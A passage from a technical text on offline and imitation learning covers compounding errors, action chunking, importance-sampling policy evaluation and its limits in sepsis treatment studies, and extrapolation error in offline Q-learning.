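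Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a copied policy's errors can compound even in a stable system. They considered smooth, deterministic systems and experts, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially both without control and under the expert's control. For some families of these problems, any smooth, deterministic copy makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

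The proof uses two plants, somewhat like plants P and Q in the previous section, except that both of these settle by themselves. Each has its own expert, whose policy would destabilise the other plant. The demonstrations do not determine which plant the learner faces. Applying no input would keep both plants stable but would copy the expert poorly. A smooth policy that follows the demonstrations closely destabilises one of the two. In a simulation of such a system by Simchowitz and colleagues, applying no input or random inputs produced larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller ones in the end.

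These assumptions separate the two results:

| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert | Exact in most episodes, which is realistic for discrete choices | Only approximate, because actions are real numbers |
| Copy | Any family of policies that includes the expert's, with one rule for all steps | Smooth, reacting only to the current state, with any randomness independent of the state |
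| System | Arbitrary | Unknown to the learner, deterministic, stable with and without the expert |
| Loss in use | No dependence on the horizon if the total reward is bounded | Exponential in the horizon in the worst case |

The negative result covers every method that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning, if it produces a copy of this simple kind. It does not cover copies that commit to several actions at a time or whose randomness varies strongly with the state. It also does not hold if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out, in which case plain cloning is enough. If the system is unstable without control, however, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no type of copy avoids exponential growth in error in the worst case when the data come only from the expert's normal operation.

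### Action chunking

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) set out to explain two practices that robot engineers had already found helpful. The first, action chunking, changes the policy but not the data. The policy observes the state once, computes the next several actions, and carries them out without observing the state again.

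Acting without new observations can help because a bad reaction to a small deviation may be worse than no reaction. If a deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step on its own, and the copy's faulty reaction adds back 0.2 of the current deviation, a copy that reacts at every step multiplies the deviation by 1.1 each time, or by 2.6 over ten steps. If the copy instead plans a chunk of ten actions in advance, using an internal model in which the deviation halves at every step, its faulty reactions fade over the chunk (0.2 of the original deviation, then 0.1, then 0.05). After ten steps the real deviation is down to about half. In this example, chunks of four or more steps are long enough for deviations to shrink.

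Zhang and colleagues proved that if a system is stable without control, executing actions in sufficiently long chunks keeps the copy's error in use within a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data, however long the task runs. The proof assumes that the copy would be stable in its own internal model of the system, though that model need not be accurate. The chunks can be short, because the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. Predicting many actions but executing only the first does not help.

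On a difficult simulated robot-arm task with 100 demonstrations, somewhat longer chunks sharply raised the success rate. The policy chose positions for the robot's hand, and a conventional low-level controller moved the hand there, so the system the policy controlled was stable. On a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance. A deviation that grows by 20% per step when left uncorrected is about six times as large by the end of a ten-step chunk.

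### Noise in the demonstrations

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change how the expert's data are collected. In part of the episodes the expert works normally. In the rest, the following happens at each step:

1. The expert sees the current state and chooses an action.
2. The equipment carries out that action plus a small random amount.
3. The log records the state and the action that the expert chose, without the random amount.

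The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the expert's next action shows how to bring it back. ALVINN's human driver never demonstrated these recoveries. Zhang and colleagues proved that with an even mixture of clean and noisy episodes, the copy's error in use is at most proportional to T/σ² times its error on the demonstrations, where σ is the size of the noise, so the error no longer grows exponentially. The proof requires that the system be stable under the expert and that both the dynamics and the expert's policy be smooth.

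On the simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues added noise that shifted each motor command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Recording the expert's intended action improved the copy, but recording the noisy action instead ruined it. They also included episodes without noise, because noise in a nonlinear system shifts the average path, and a copy trained only on noisy episodes can keep an error that more data will not remove. The proportion of clean episodes made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. On this robot, large enough noise worked about as well as DAgger, although Zhang and colleagues collected all the data at once and never let the learner act during training.

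Random noise pushes the system furthest in the directions in which the copy's errors grow fastest, so the log contains the most corrections there. In directions where inputs hardly move the state, the copy's errors hardly grow. The noise therefore does not have to excite every part of the system, though it would have to if the purpose were to identify the plant.

Such noise is a small amount of exploration. Because an expert corrects it, it is much milder than a learner's trial and error, but it is safe only if the expert can correct every push in time and the equipment can tolerate it. A simulated robot can take a random push of a fifth of its full range on every motor, but few plant managers would allow that on a reactor. Smaller noise is safer, but halving σ makes the bound four times as large. Nobody can add noise to an existing log, so an engineer with only old records has to hope that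 the operators occasionally strayed and recovered by themselves.

### Driving with 100,000 miles of examples

A policy cloned from a large driving log can still do worse in rare, difficult situations. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), a study from the self-driving car company Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate program rated the segments by how likely they were to lead to a collision or near miss. A policy cloned from the whole range of segments hit something or left the road in 4.35% of ordinary test segments and in 9.74% of the hardest 1%.

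The researchers then compared four methods, all trained on the hardest 10% of segments. MGAIL, like cloning, is an imitation method, but it trains its policy in a simulator, where the policy encounters the results of its own mistakes. SAC is reinforcement learning without demonstrations. BC-SAC, which the researchers proposed, adds the cloning loss to SAC. Its reward only penalises getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road.

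| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The 38% improvement that Lu and colleagues report is over MGAIL, and the improvement over plain cloning is 55%. On the hardest segments, about half of the gain over cloning comes from practice in a simulator and the rest from the explicit penalty for danger, though the simulator's share is uncertain because results varied considerably between training runs. Over all segments, BC-SAC had slightly more failures than MGAIL and also made less progress along the route, so the benefit is concentrated where examples are scarce.

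All of this happened in simulation, where the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not react. Lu and colleagues classified 40 BC-SAC failures. In 15 of them, another road user ran into the car after it had left the recorded path. Some of these collisions would probably not happen in real traffic, where other drivers brake.

### The expert as the limit

Even without compounding errors, a copy is only as good as the policy it copies. Foster and colleagues bound how far the copy falls short of the expert, but the expert can be any policy, so a perfect copy of a dangerous driver has a shortfall of zero. The polymer-plant operators in the previous section who overshoot a setpoint to save time would pass on this habit along with their skill, because the loss measures only agreement with the log, not what happened afterwards.

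A copy can do better than its source when the source's errors are random slips. Suppose an operator takes the right action 90% of the time and slips at random otherwise. The operator gets through 20 decisions without a slip only about 12% of the time. A copy that always takes the operator's most frequent action in each state makes none of these errors. Pomerleau used a similar idea when he replaced some of ALVINN's examples at random to keep the driver's momentary steering errors from accumulating in the pool. But always taking the most frequent action also discards rare actions, even good ones. In the boiler example, it would discard the 5% of pushes, which may have been the controller's best decisions. It also keeps any consistent bad habit, because that is the most frequent action.

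A learner can tell whether the rare pushes were mistakes or good decisions only by looking at what happened after them, as the program in Smart and Kaelbling's corridor robot did.

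## Estimating a new policy by reweighting the logs

The boiler log records what happened after each push, but the controller that produced it pushed in only 5% of its normal-state decisions. Averaging the logged returns gives the value of that controller. To estimate the value of a policy that pushes twice as often, an engineer has to give more weight to the episodes that the new policy would produce more often and less weight to those it would produce less often. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Estimating one policy's value from another policy's log is called off-policy evaluation. Hospitals particularly need it because they cannot switch to a new treatment policy just to see how many patients survive.

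### Coverage and the importance ratio

Reweighting cannot create episodes that the log lacks. It therefore requires coverage, which *Monte Carlo Methods* states as a condition on the two policies:

if π(a|s) > 0, then b(a|s) > 0

The behaviour policy must therefore randomise in every state where it differs from the target policy, though the target policy itself may be deterministic. A log from a fully deterministic controller satisfies the condition only for the controller's own policy.

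To find the right weight for an episode, compare how likely it is under the two policies. Starting from state S₀, the probability that the target policy produces the actions and states A₀, S₁, A₁, S₂ and so on is

π(A₀|S₀) · p(S₁|S₀,A₀) · π(A₁|S₁) · p(S₂|S₁,A₁) · …

where p(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The probability under the behaviour policy is the same product with b in place of π. The p factors describe the boiler, which responds to a push in the same way whoever ordered it, so they are identical in both products. Dividing one by the other cancels them and leaves the importance ratio:

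ρ = [π(A₀|S₀) / b(A₀|S₀)] · [π(A₁|S₁) / b(A₁|S₁)] · …

with one factor for each of the T decisions. The engineer can therefore calculate ρ without knowing anything about how the boiler works. Multiplying each logged return G by its ratio gives the right answer on average. An episode turns up in the log with its probability under b, and multiplying by ρ replaces this with its probability under π, so the expected value of ρG is the value of the target policy.

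The denominators have to be correct, however, and for clinicians they are only estimates, which a hidden confounder can distort.

Reweighting still produces an estimate when coverage is missing, without any warning. For example, the boiler log cannot be used to evaluate a policy that always pushes at high pressure, because every logged episode that reached high pressure contains a vent and so has a ratio of zero. The weighted average then comes only from episodes in which the pressure never rose, and a policy that might burst the boiler looks safe. The average of the ratios is a useful check, since it should be close to 1 when coverage holds. If a third of the logged episodes reached high pressure, and the two policies agreed in the normal state, the average would be about two thirds.

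### Ordinary and weighted estimates

There are two common ways to average n reweighted returns. Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of episodes, and weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the ratios:

ordinary: (ρ₁G₁ + … + ρₙGₙ) / n

weighted: (ρ₁G₁ + … + ρₙGₙ) / (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ)

The difference between the ordinary and weighted estimates is easiest to see after a single episode. In Sutton and Barto's blackjack example, the behaviour policy hits or sticks with equal probability, so each decision that agrees with the target policy doubles the ratio. If the first game is a win with three decisions, all agreeing with the target policy, the weighted estimate is +1 but the ordinary estimate is +8, even though no game pays more than +1.

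The weighted estimate is biased. After one game it equals that game's result, so its expected value is the value of random play rather than of the new policy. This bias shrinks to zero as games accumulate. The ordinary estimate is unbiased when each episode counts once, but its variance has no upper limit. The weighted estimate never gives a single return a weight above 1, and if the returns are bounded, its variance goes to zero even when the variance of the ratios is infinite. Sutton and Barto strongly prefer the weighted estimate in practice. Over 100 repetitions of the blackjack experiment, its error was much lower than the ordinary estimate's in the early games.

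Their example of infinite variance has only one state and two actions. Going right ends the episode with no reward. Going left returns to the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the episode with a reward of 1. The target policy always goes left, so it always collects the reward eventually and its value is 1. The behaviour policy picks left or right with equal probability.

An episode that consists of k moves to the left has a ratio of 2ᵏ, and the behaviour policy produces it with probability 0.5ᵏ · 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ · 0.1. All other episodes have a ratio of zero. The expected square of the reweighted return is the sum over k of the probability times the squared ratio:

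0.2 · (1 + 1.8 + 1.8² + 1.8³ + …) = ∞

In ten runs of this example, the ordinary estimate had still not settled at 1 after millions of episodes, because much of the value comes from long episodes that the log hardly ever contains. Episodes with more than 20 moves to the left account for 12% of the target policy's value, but the behaviour policy produces one only about once in 95 million attempts. A typical log of a million episodes has none, so its estimate is too low. If one does occur, its ratio is at least two million and it pushes the estimate far too high. The weighted estimate is exactly 1 from the first episode that ends with a move to the left, because every episode with a ratio above zero has a return of 1. In problems where returns differ, the weighted estimate also depends heavily on the few episodes with large ratios.

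### How the effective sample shrinks with the horizon

Consider only the boiler's decisions in the normal state, and a target policy that pushes in 10% of them. A logged push has a ratio of 10/5 = 2 and a logged hold a ratio of 90/95, or about 0.95. The mean squared ratio for one decision is

0.05 · 2² + 0.95 · (90/95)² = 20/19 ≈ 1.05

and for T decisions it is (20/19)ᵀ. Dividing the number of episodes by this figure gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of episodes under the target policy itself that would be equally informative. From an actual log, analysts usually estimate it as the square of the sum of the ratios divided by the sum of their squares.

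| Target policy in the normal state | Decisions per episode | Mean squared ratio | Effective size of 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes 10% of the time | 10 | 1.67 | about 6,000 |
| Pushes 10% of the time | 100 | 169 | about 59 |
| Always pushes | 10 | 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion | practically 0 |

The first policy differs only slightly from the controller at each decision, but these differences multiply over 100 decisions. An episode with five pushes, the average number, has a ratio of 0.19, and one with ten has a ratio of 7.9. An episode with fifteen pushes, which occurs about once in 10,000 episodes, has a ratio of 331 and counts as much as 1,700 episodes with five pushes. The effective sample size halves with every 13 or 14 additional decisions.

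For the policy that always pushes, only episodes with ten pushes out of ten have a ratio above zero. The old controller had a 5% chance of making each push, so it produces such an episode about once in ten trillion. Coverage holds mathematically because that 5% is above zero, but no realistic log would contain a usable episode.

The same difficulty slows learning. Sutton and Barto describe a method that uses reweighted returns to improve a policy step by step. It works backwards from the end of each logged episode and stops at the first action that the improved policy would not have taken, so it learns only from the tails of episodes. If the improved boiler policy always pushes, one logged episode in 400 ends with two pushes. They warn that this could greatly slow learning about the early parts of long episodes.

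### Ways to reduce the variance

The simplest remedy is to drop the ratios that cannot affect a given reward. A reward at the third decision does not depend on the fourth, so its weight needs only the first three ratios. The later ratios each have an expected value of 1 and add only noise. If each of 100 boiler decisions earns an equally large reward, the mean square of these per-decision weights rises from 1.05 for the first reward to 169 for the last, and averages 34. Dropping the later ratios leaves the estimate unbiased, but it doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, as when a hospital counts survivors. Per-decision weights are also hard to combine with the weighted average. Sutton and Barto wrote in 2018 that every such estimator they knew of failed to converge to the true value even with unlimited data, although later medical researchers have used a version they describe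 as consistent.

Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts the return from each action. For a single decision the estimate is

V̂(s) + ρ · (R − Q̂(s,a))

where Q̂(s,a) is the model's prediction for the logged action and V̂(s) its average prediction over the actions that the target policy would choose. The ratio now multiplies only the model's error. If the errors are a tenth as large as the rewards, the variance due to the ratios falls to about a hundredth. The estimate converges to the truth if either the model or the behaviour probabilities are correct. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, consider this protection of limited use in healthcare, because with complex and sparse records both may be wrong.

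Another approach replaces the product of ratios by a single ratio for each state and action, which compares how often the target policy and the behaviour policy would reach that state and take that action. If extra pushes had no effect on the boiler's pressure, these ratios would be 2 for a push and 0.95 for a hold, and the mean square would stay at 1.05 however long the episode. But pushes do affect the pressure. The engineer has to estimate how often the target policy would bring the boiler to each state, and that depends on the dynamics, which had conveniently cancelled out of the product. The price of the lower variance is therefore a possible bias. (Theorists call the largest of these ratios a concentrability coefficient.)

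Fitted Q evaluation avoids ratios altogether. It starts with an arbitrary estimate Q of the value of each action in each state and then repeats a regression. For each logged step from state s to state s' with reward r, it fits a new Q(s,a) to the number

r + γ · Q(s', π(s'))

which is the reward plus the discounted value, on the previous estimate, of the action that the target policy would take next. After enough rounds the estimate should settle at the value of the target policy. Variance no longer multiplies with the horizon. However, the formula asks for the value of π(s') even when nobody in the log took that action in that state, and then the regression can only guess.

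An example from August 2026 shows how such an estimate can go wrong. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) learned a steroid dosing policy from the records of 3,070 patients. Fitted Q evaluation estimated the policy's value at 1.94 and the clinicians' at 1.84, with narrow confidence intervals that did not overlap. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and one version added daily bonuses of at most 0.15 for up to seven days. Since 38.6% of the patients died, the survival part averages about 0.23, and even the maximum bonus every day would bring the total to only about 1.28. The clinicians' estimated value is thus higher than their actual results allow. The intervals measure sampling error but not this kind of bias, so the difference of 0.10 is weak evidence that the learned policy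 is better.

Anybody can run the same check before trusting an estimator. Averaging the outcomes in the log gives the value of the behaviour policy, and an estimator that gets this value wrong is unlikely to do better on an untried policy.

### A lower bound instead of a best guess

An engineer who has to decide whether to install a new policy may care less about its most likely value than about a value it will almost certainly reach. A high-confidence lower bound subtracts a margin from the estimate, so that the true value lies below the result in at most, say, 5% of cases. For n independent episodes whose reweighted returns lie between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the margin

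M · √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n)

If the boiler's returns lie between 0 and 1 and no reweighting is needed, M is 1, and 150 episodes are enough for a margin of 0.1. If the target policy instead pushes 10% of the time over ten decisions, an episode of ten pushes has a ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so M is 1,024. Even with 10,000 episodes, the margin is then about 12.5. This gives a lower bound of around −12, which is useless because the returns cannot be negative.

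Capping the ratios makes the bound usable. If the engineer replaces every ratio above 12 with 12, the margin falls from 12.5 to 0.15. This changes only episodes with five or more pushes, which the target policy produces less than 0.2% of the time. Because returns cannot be negative, capping can only lower the expected estimate, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Missing coverage also leaves the bound valid for an ordinary estimate, because episodes missing from the log count as zero. With the weighted estimate, or if an explosion has a negative return, capping or missing coverage may make the bound invalid.

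The guarantee covers only chance variation in which episodes entered the log. It assumes that the behaviour probabilities are correct and that the engineer chose the policy without looking at the test episodes. Someone who tests 20 worthless policies at the 5% level should expect about one to pass.

### Sepsis, from the AI Clinician to OVISS

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. In 2018, a system called the AI Clinician made this a standard problem for offline learning. It learned from hospital records how to adjust fluids and vasopressors. According to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's 2025 appraisal of a later study, the system's developers concluded that the treatments it selected were on average better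 than those of human clinicians. That conclusion was also an estimate from past records. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis therapy, says such systems need careful validation, attention to causes and prospective evaluation before any hospital deploys them.

Patients in septic shock first receive the drug norepinephrine, and doctors disagree about when to add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for this narrower decision from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommends whether to start vasopressin. The researchers then evaluated it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

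In the outside hospitals, clinicians gave vasopressin to 31% of patients. Under the rule, 87% would have received it. They would also have started it earlier (a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five) and while on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Two separate analyses favoured the rule.

The first used weighted importance sampling and found that the rule would earn 31 more reward points per patient than the clinicians did, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. These points are hard to translate into lives. According to The Bottom Line, a death subtracted 20 points, each hour of survival added one, and improvements in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose added between one and three. The 31-point difference is therefore larger than the penalty for a death. The Bottom Line calculates that a patient who left intensive care for an ordinary ward after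 24 hours would score the same as one who died there after 44 hours. When the researchers gave the non-mortality components equal weights, the learned policy no longer did better than the clinicians.

The second analysis produced the headline figure, an odds ratio of 0.81 for death in hospital (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). At a death rate of 40%, this corresponds to a fall to about 35%. But the figure comes from comparing patients whose treatment happened to match the rule with those whose treatment did not, after statistical adjustment, so it does not directly estimate how many patients would die if a hospital followed the rule.

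The gap between 31% and 87% matters for both analyses because at least 56% of the patients never received vasopressin although the rule would have given it. Under a strict reading of the rule, each of these patients has an importance ratio of zero. The Bottom Line observes that the evaluation therefore relies on the cases where the rule and the clinicians agreed, which are probably the clear-cut ones, and that the remaining cases get large and unstable weights. The researchers capped the weights in the second analysis, which stabilises the result but can bias it. The Bottom Line also objects that the learning method could choose, without penalty, actions that no clinician had taken in a given state.

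Kalimouttou and colleagues checked carefully for confounding. For example, they tested whether their method would find an effect on whether a patient died in an odd or an even time block, which the treatment could not influence. They also reported an E-value of 1.46, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, explain that a factor associated with both vasopressin use and death by at least 46% each could account for the whole effect. By the same standard formula, associations of about 27% would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect.

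Murray and colleagues point out that the data did not include antibiotics, bacterial cultures, other vasopressors or whether doctors had managed to remove the source of the infection, all of which affect survival and may affect the decision to start vasopressin. The result is also better than earlier randomised trials would suggest. Murray and colleagues report that, across these trials, the risk of death with vasopressin-type drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The trials may have missed a real benefit because they did not tailor the starting time to each patient, and some later analyses support this. But OVISS cannot settle the question, because it compares patients whom doctors had chosen to treat differently.

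### What the effective sample size reveals

Perera and colleagues, who introduced their Smart Imitator as a way of learning from imperfect clinical decisions, report effective sample sizes alongside their estimates. They studied fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, with one decision every four hours. They compared two versions of their own method (SI-S1 and SI-S2) with five existing ones:

| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
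|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 37,915 | 9.40 | 21.4% |
| NFQ | 80 | 12.80 | 16.0% |
| POfD | 91 | 3.85 | 18.6% |
| IC-GAIL | 251 | 7.44 | 18.3% |
| ACIL | 545 | 0.83 | 17.3% |
| SI-S1 | 733 | 19.66 | 12.2% |
| SI-S2 | 860 | 20.40 | 11.9% |
| D3QN | 1,266 | 3.47 | 14.8% |

Perera and colleagues explain that the clinicians' figure of 37,915 is the number of interventions in the test set, so each unit is a single treatment decision, not a patient. The main text gives 12,305 sepsis patients, a quarter of them in the test set, which makes about 12 decisions per patient. The evidence for the learned policies therefore amounts to between 7 and about 100 patients, and for SI-S2 about 70. The abstract gives a higher total of 19,711 patient trajectories, which would raise the range to between 10 and about 165. In either case, the reweighting loses at least 96% of the test data. The diabetes part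 of the study has the same problem, with effective sizes between 48 and 357 out of 5,452.

The estimated returns and the estimated mortality also conflict. Four of the learned policies have a lower return than the clinicians, yet all four have a lower estimated mortality. The return is a reweighted average with per-decision weights. To estimate mortality, the researchers grouped patient trajectories by expected return and counted how many patients in each group had died. Because the mortality estimate depends on these expected returns, it can be low even for a policy with a low reweighted return. This conflict and the small effective sample are reasons to doubt the large estimated fall in mortality, from 21% to 12%.

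### A policy that mostly agrees with the clinicians

The learned policies in that table lose so much data because they differ from clinicians at so many decisions. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, took the opposite approach and designed a policy that departs from clinicians only where it seems to matter. The treatment was loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid from the body, for patients who needed oxygen when they arrived at a Michigan hospital. Each day, for up to eight days, the policy decides whether to give the drug. Short episodes and only two possible actions already keep the ratios fairly small. The researchers' pipeline, called PROP-RL, adds several safeguards:

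1. They trained on 29,765 hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and kept the 6,805 stays from 2019 for the final test.
2. They grouped patients' conditions into a small number of states, 60 in the final version, and checked that patients moved between states and that no few states dominated the data.
3. They estimated how often clinicians gave the drug in each state. As a check, they used this estimate to predict the death rate under the clinicians in 2019. The prediction and the actual rate were both 6.2%.
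4. During learning, they steered the policy away from actions that clinicians rarely took and from parts of the data with high uncertainty.
5. They chose the settings, including the definition of the states, by comparing results over ten different random splits of the training data, and rejected policies with a small effective sample size.
6. In states where neither action seemed to make much difference to survival, the final policy leaves the decision to the clinician.

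The final policy defers to clinicians in 36 of the 60 states and recommends what most clinicians already do in another 22. In the remaining two, it always recommends the drug, while clinicians gave it about 35% of the time. The patients in these two states were somewhat older and had mildly impaired kidneys, which may explain why clinicians hesitated.

The effective sample size on the test data was 3,168 out of 6,805 stays, or 47%. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two disputed states, it was 550, or 26%. This agrees with the boiler calculation, because a policy that always takes an action clinicians take 35% of the time has a mean squared ratio of about 2.9 per decision, and these patients spent an average of 1.4 days in the disputed states.

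Across all test stays, estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%. Lee and colleagues report a one-sided P value of 0.03, but the 95% interval for the reduction, −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, just includes zero. In the stays with a disputed state, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.8 points. This result is clearer, though 2.2% of 550 effective stays is only about 12 deaths. Three other estimators, including fitted Q evaluation and a doubly robust one, gave similar improvements, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of estimator. But they all use the same records, so none of them would correct for hidden confounders.

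Lee and colleagues also removed the safeguards one at a time. Without deference to clinicians, every policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation data, so none was worth testing. With deference but only one data split and one definition of the states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the clinicians' 6.2%. The ordinary way of developing such a policy could therefore have produced one that was probably harmful. However, staying close to clinicians allows only modest improvements, because a much better treatment that no clinician uses would never be among the candidates.

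### Prospective trials

The OVISS and PROP-RL researchers evaluated their policies only on past records, and both groups call for prospective studies. Murray and colleagues note that AI tools in critical care have typically not been used prospectively. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends treating most outputs of such algorithms as hypotheses and leaving the decision to a clinician. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that the OVISS researchers planned to introduce their model in clinical settings before expanding it nationally.

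*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that is addressing part of the clinical question without a learned policy, by comparing two fixed thresholds for starting vasopressin. Hospitals assigned to the lower threshold start it when the other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and those assigned to the higher one wait until 0.4. Care teams may still depart from the assigned threshold for an individual patient. The OVISS rule would have started vasopressin at a median dose of 0.20, and clinicians started it at a median of 0.37.

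Because assignment is random, the comparison does not depend on what the records left out. If the lower threshold saves lives, that will support starting earlier, but it won't show that a learned rule is better than a simple threshold. OVISS found its learned rule better than simple ones, but Murray and colleagues consider those simple rules clinically irrelevant. One, for example, started vasopressin only once the norepinephrine dose was above 0.7, while according to current guidelines some doctors start it between 0.25 and 0.5.

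## Learning action values from logs alone

Reweighting estimates how good a given policy is, but it doesn't produce the policy. Q-learning produces one by estimating Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The learned policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

### Q-learning's update

The learner goes through the log one decision at a time. Each entry contains a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s'. For each entry, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards a new target:

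Q(s,a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s,a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s',a')]

Here η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves, and the maximum is taken over all actions a' available in the next state. Updating one estimate using another is called bootstrapping.

This formula does not depend on who chose the action. The reward and the next state come from the plant, and the maximum replaces the operator's next action with the best available one. The learner therefore needs no action probabilities or importance ratios, though a hidden confounder can still bias its estimates. In theory, if every action keeps occurring in every state, estimates stored in a table converge to the values of the best possible policy, even if the operators were poor.

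Q-learning can also combine good parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. Suppose two operators each start a furnace once. The first heats it quickly, losing 1 point, then loads it carelessly and earns 2, for a total of 1. The second heats it slowly, losing 5, then loads it carefully and earns 10, for a total of 5. Q-learning gives careful loading a value of 10. Quick heating also leads to a warm furnace, so its value becomes −1 + 10 = 9. The learned policy heats quickly and loads carefully, which neither operator did, and earns almost twice as much as the better operator. This assumes that the furnace is in the same state after quick and slow heating.

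### Guesses that the log cannot correct

We now add invented rewards to the boiler example, with γ = 0.9. In the normal state, holding earns 1 point and keeps the pressure normal, while pushing earns 1.5 points and leads to high pressure. Venting at high pressure earns nothing and returns the boiler to normal. Holding or pushing at high pressure bursts the boiler, which loses 100 points and ends the episode. The log has no example of either action at high pressure. The best policy is to always hold in the normal state, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

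A neural network that estimates Q gives a number for every action, logged or not. Suppose it extends the pattern that firing harder earns more, and puts holding at 11 and pushing at 13 when the pressure is high. (Its estimate for venting in the normal state, which the log also lacks, happens to be low.) If all other estimates start out correct, two passes through the log with η = 1 give these values:

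| State and action | In the log? | True value | Start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, hold | yes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12.9 |
| Normal, push | yes | 9.6 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| High, vent | yes | 9 | 9 | 9 | 11.9 |
| High, hold | no | −100 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| High, push | no | −100 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

In the first pass, pushing in the normal state gets the target 1.5 + 0.9 · 13 = 13.2, because the maximum at high pressure is now a guess. In the second pass, the error spreads to holding and venting, even though the log shows exactly what those actions do. The learned policy pushes in the normal state and again at high pressure. Its estimated value is 13.2, but its actual value is 1.5 − 0.9 · 100 = −88.5.

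Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. It can occur even when the network's estimates are correct on average. Suppose three actions are all worth 9, and each estimate is 3 too high or 3 too low with equal probability. The highest estimate is 12 unless all three are too low, so it averages 11.25. Fitted Q evaluation also uses estimates for unlogged actions, but only for the action that the target policy takes, whereas Q-learning uses the highest estimate.

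A learner that acts would discover the mistake the first time it pushed at high pressure, because it would record a loss of 100 and its estimate would fall sharply. But that correction would destroy the boiler, and learning from the log was meant to avoid such unsafe exploration. Where mistakes do little harm, overestimation can even be useful, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, because it leads an acting learner to try uncertain actions and collect the missing data. An offline learner makes the same overestimates but cannot test them until training is over.

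### Estimates that grow without limit

In the table, the two guesses stayed at 11 and 13. A real network does not hold them fixed, because the same weights produce all its estimates. Suppose its estimate for pushing at high pressure is always 1.2 times its estimate for pushing in the normal state, which we can call q. Each pass then replaces q with

1.5 + 0.9 · 1.2q = 1.5 + 1.08q

Starting from 10, q rises to 12.3, 14.8 and 17.5, and it never stops growing.

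This happens only when three conditions hold together. The learner bootstraps, meaning it uses its own estimate to compute its targets. It uses function approximation, meaning a formula such as a network instead of a table with a separate entry for each action. And it learns off-policy, from data that lack the actions it prefers. If the targets were actual returns, there would be no feedback, and in a table the guess would stay at 13. If the data came from the learned policy itself, they would include pushes at high pressure, and the losses would pull the estimate down. Sutton and Barto call the combination of all three the deadly triad. It does not always lead to divergence, but offline Q-learning with a neural network normally meets all three conditions.

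### The experiment that exposed the problem

Researchers had assumed that methods designed for off-policy data could learn from any sufficiently large log. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, including one that hops on a single leg. They used DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions, which trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions with high estimates. A DDPG learner that never acted itself received three kinds of log:

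- The "final buffer" log contained everything that another DDPG learner had experienced in a million steps of training, with strong random noise added to its actions to widen coverage.
- In the "concurrent" setting, one DDPG learner acted with milder noise while a second learned from the same growing log at the same time.
- The "imitation" log contained a million steps from a fully trained policy acting as the expert.

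In all three cases, the learner that did not act performed significantly worse than the policy that produced the data. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the two learners used the same method on the same data and still performed very differently in every trial. Only one of them collected data about its own preferred actions. Value estimates were unstable even with the wide coverage of the final buffer.

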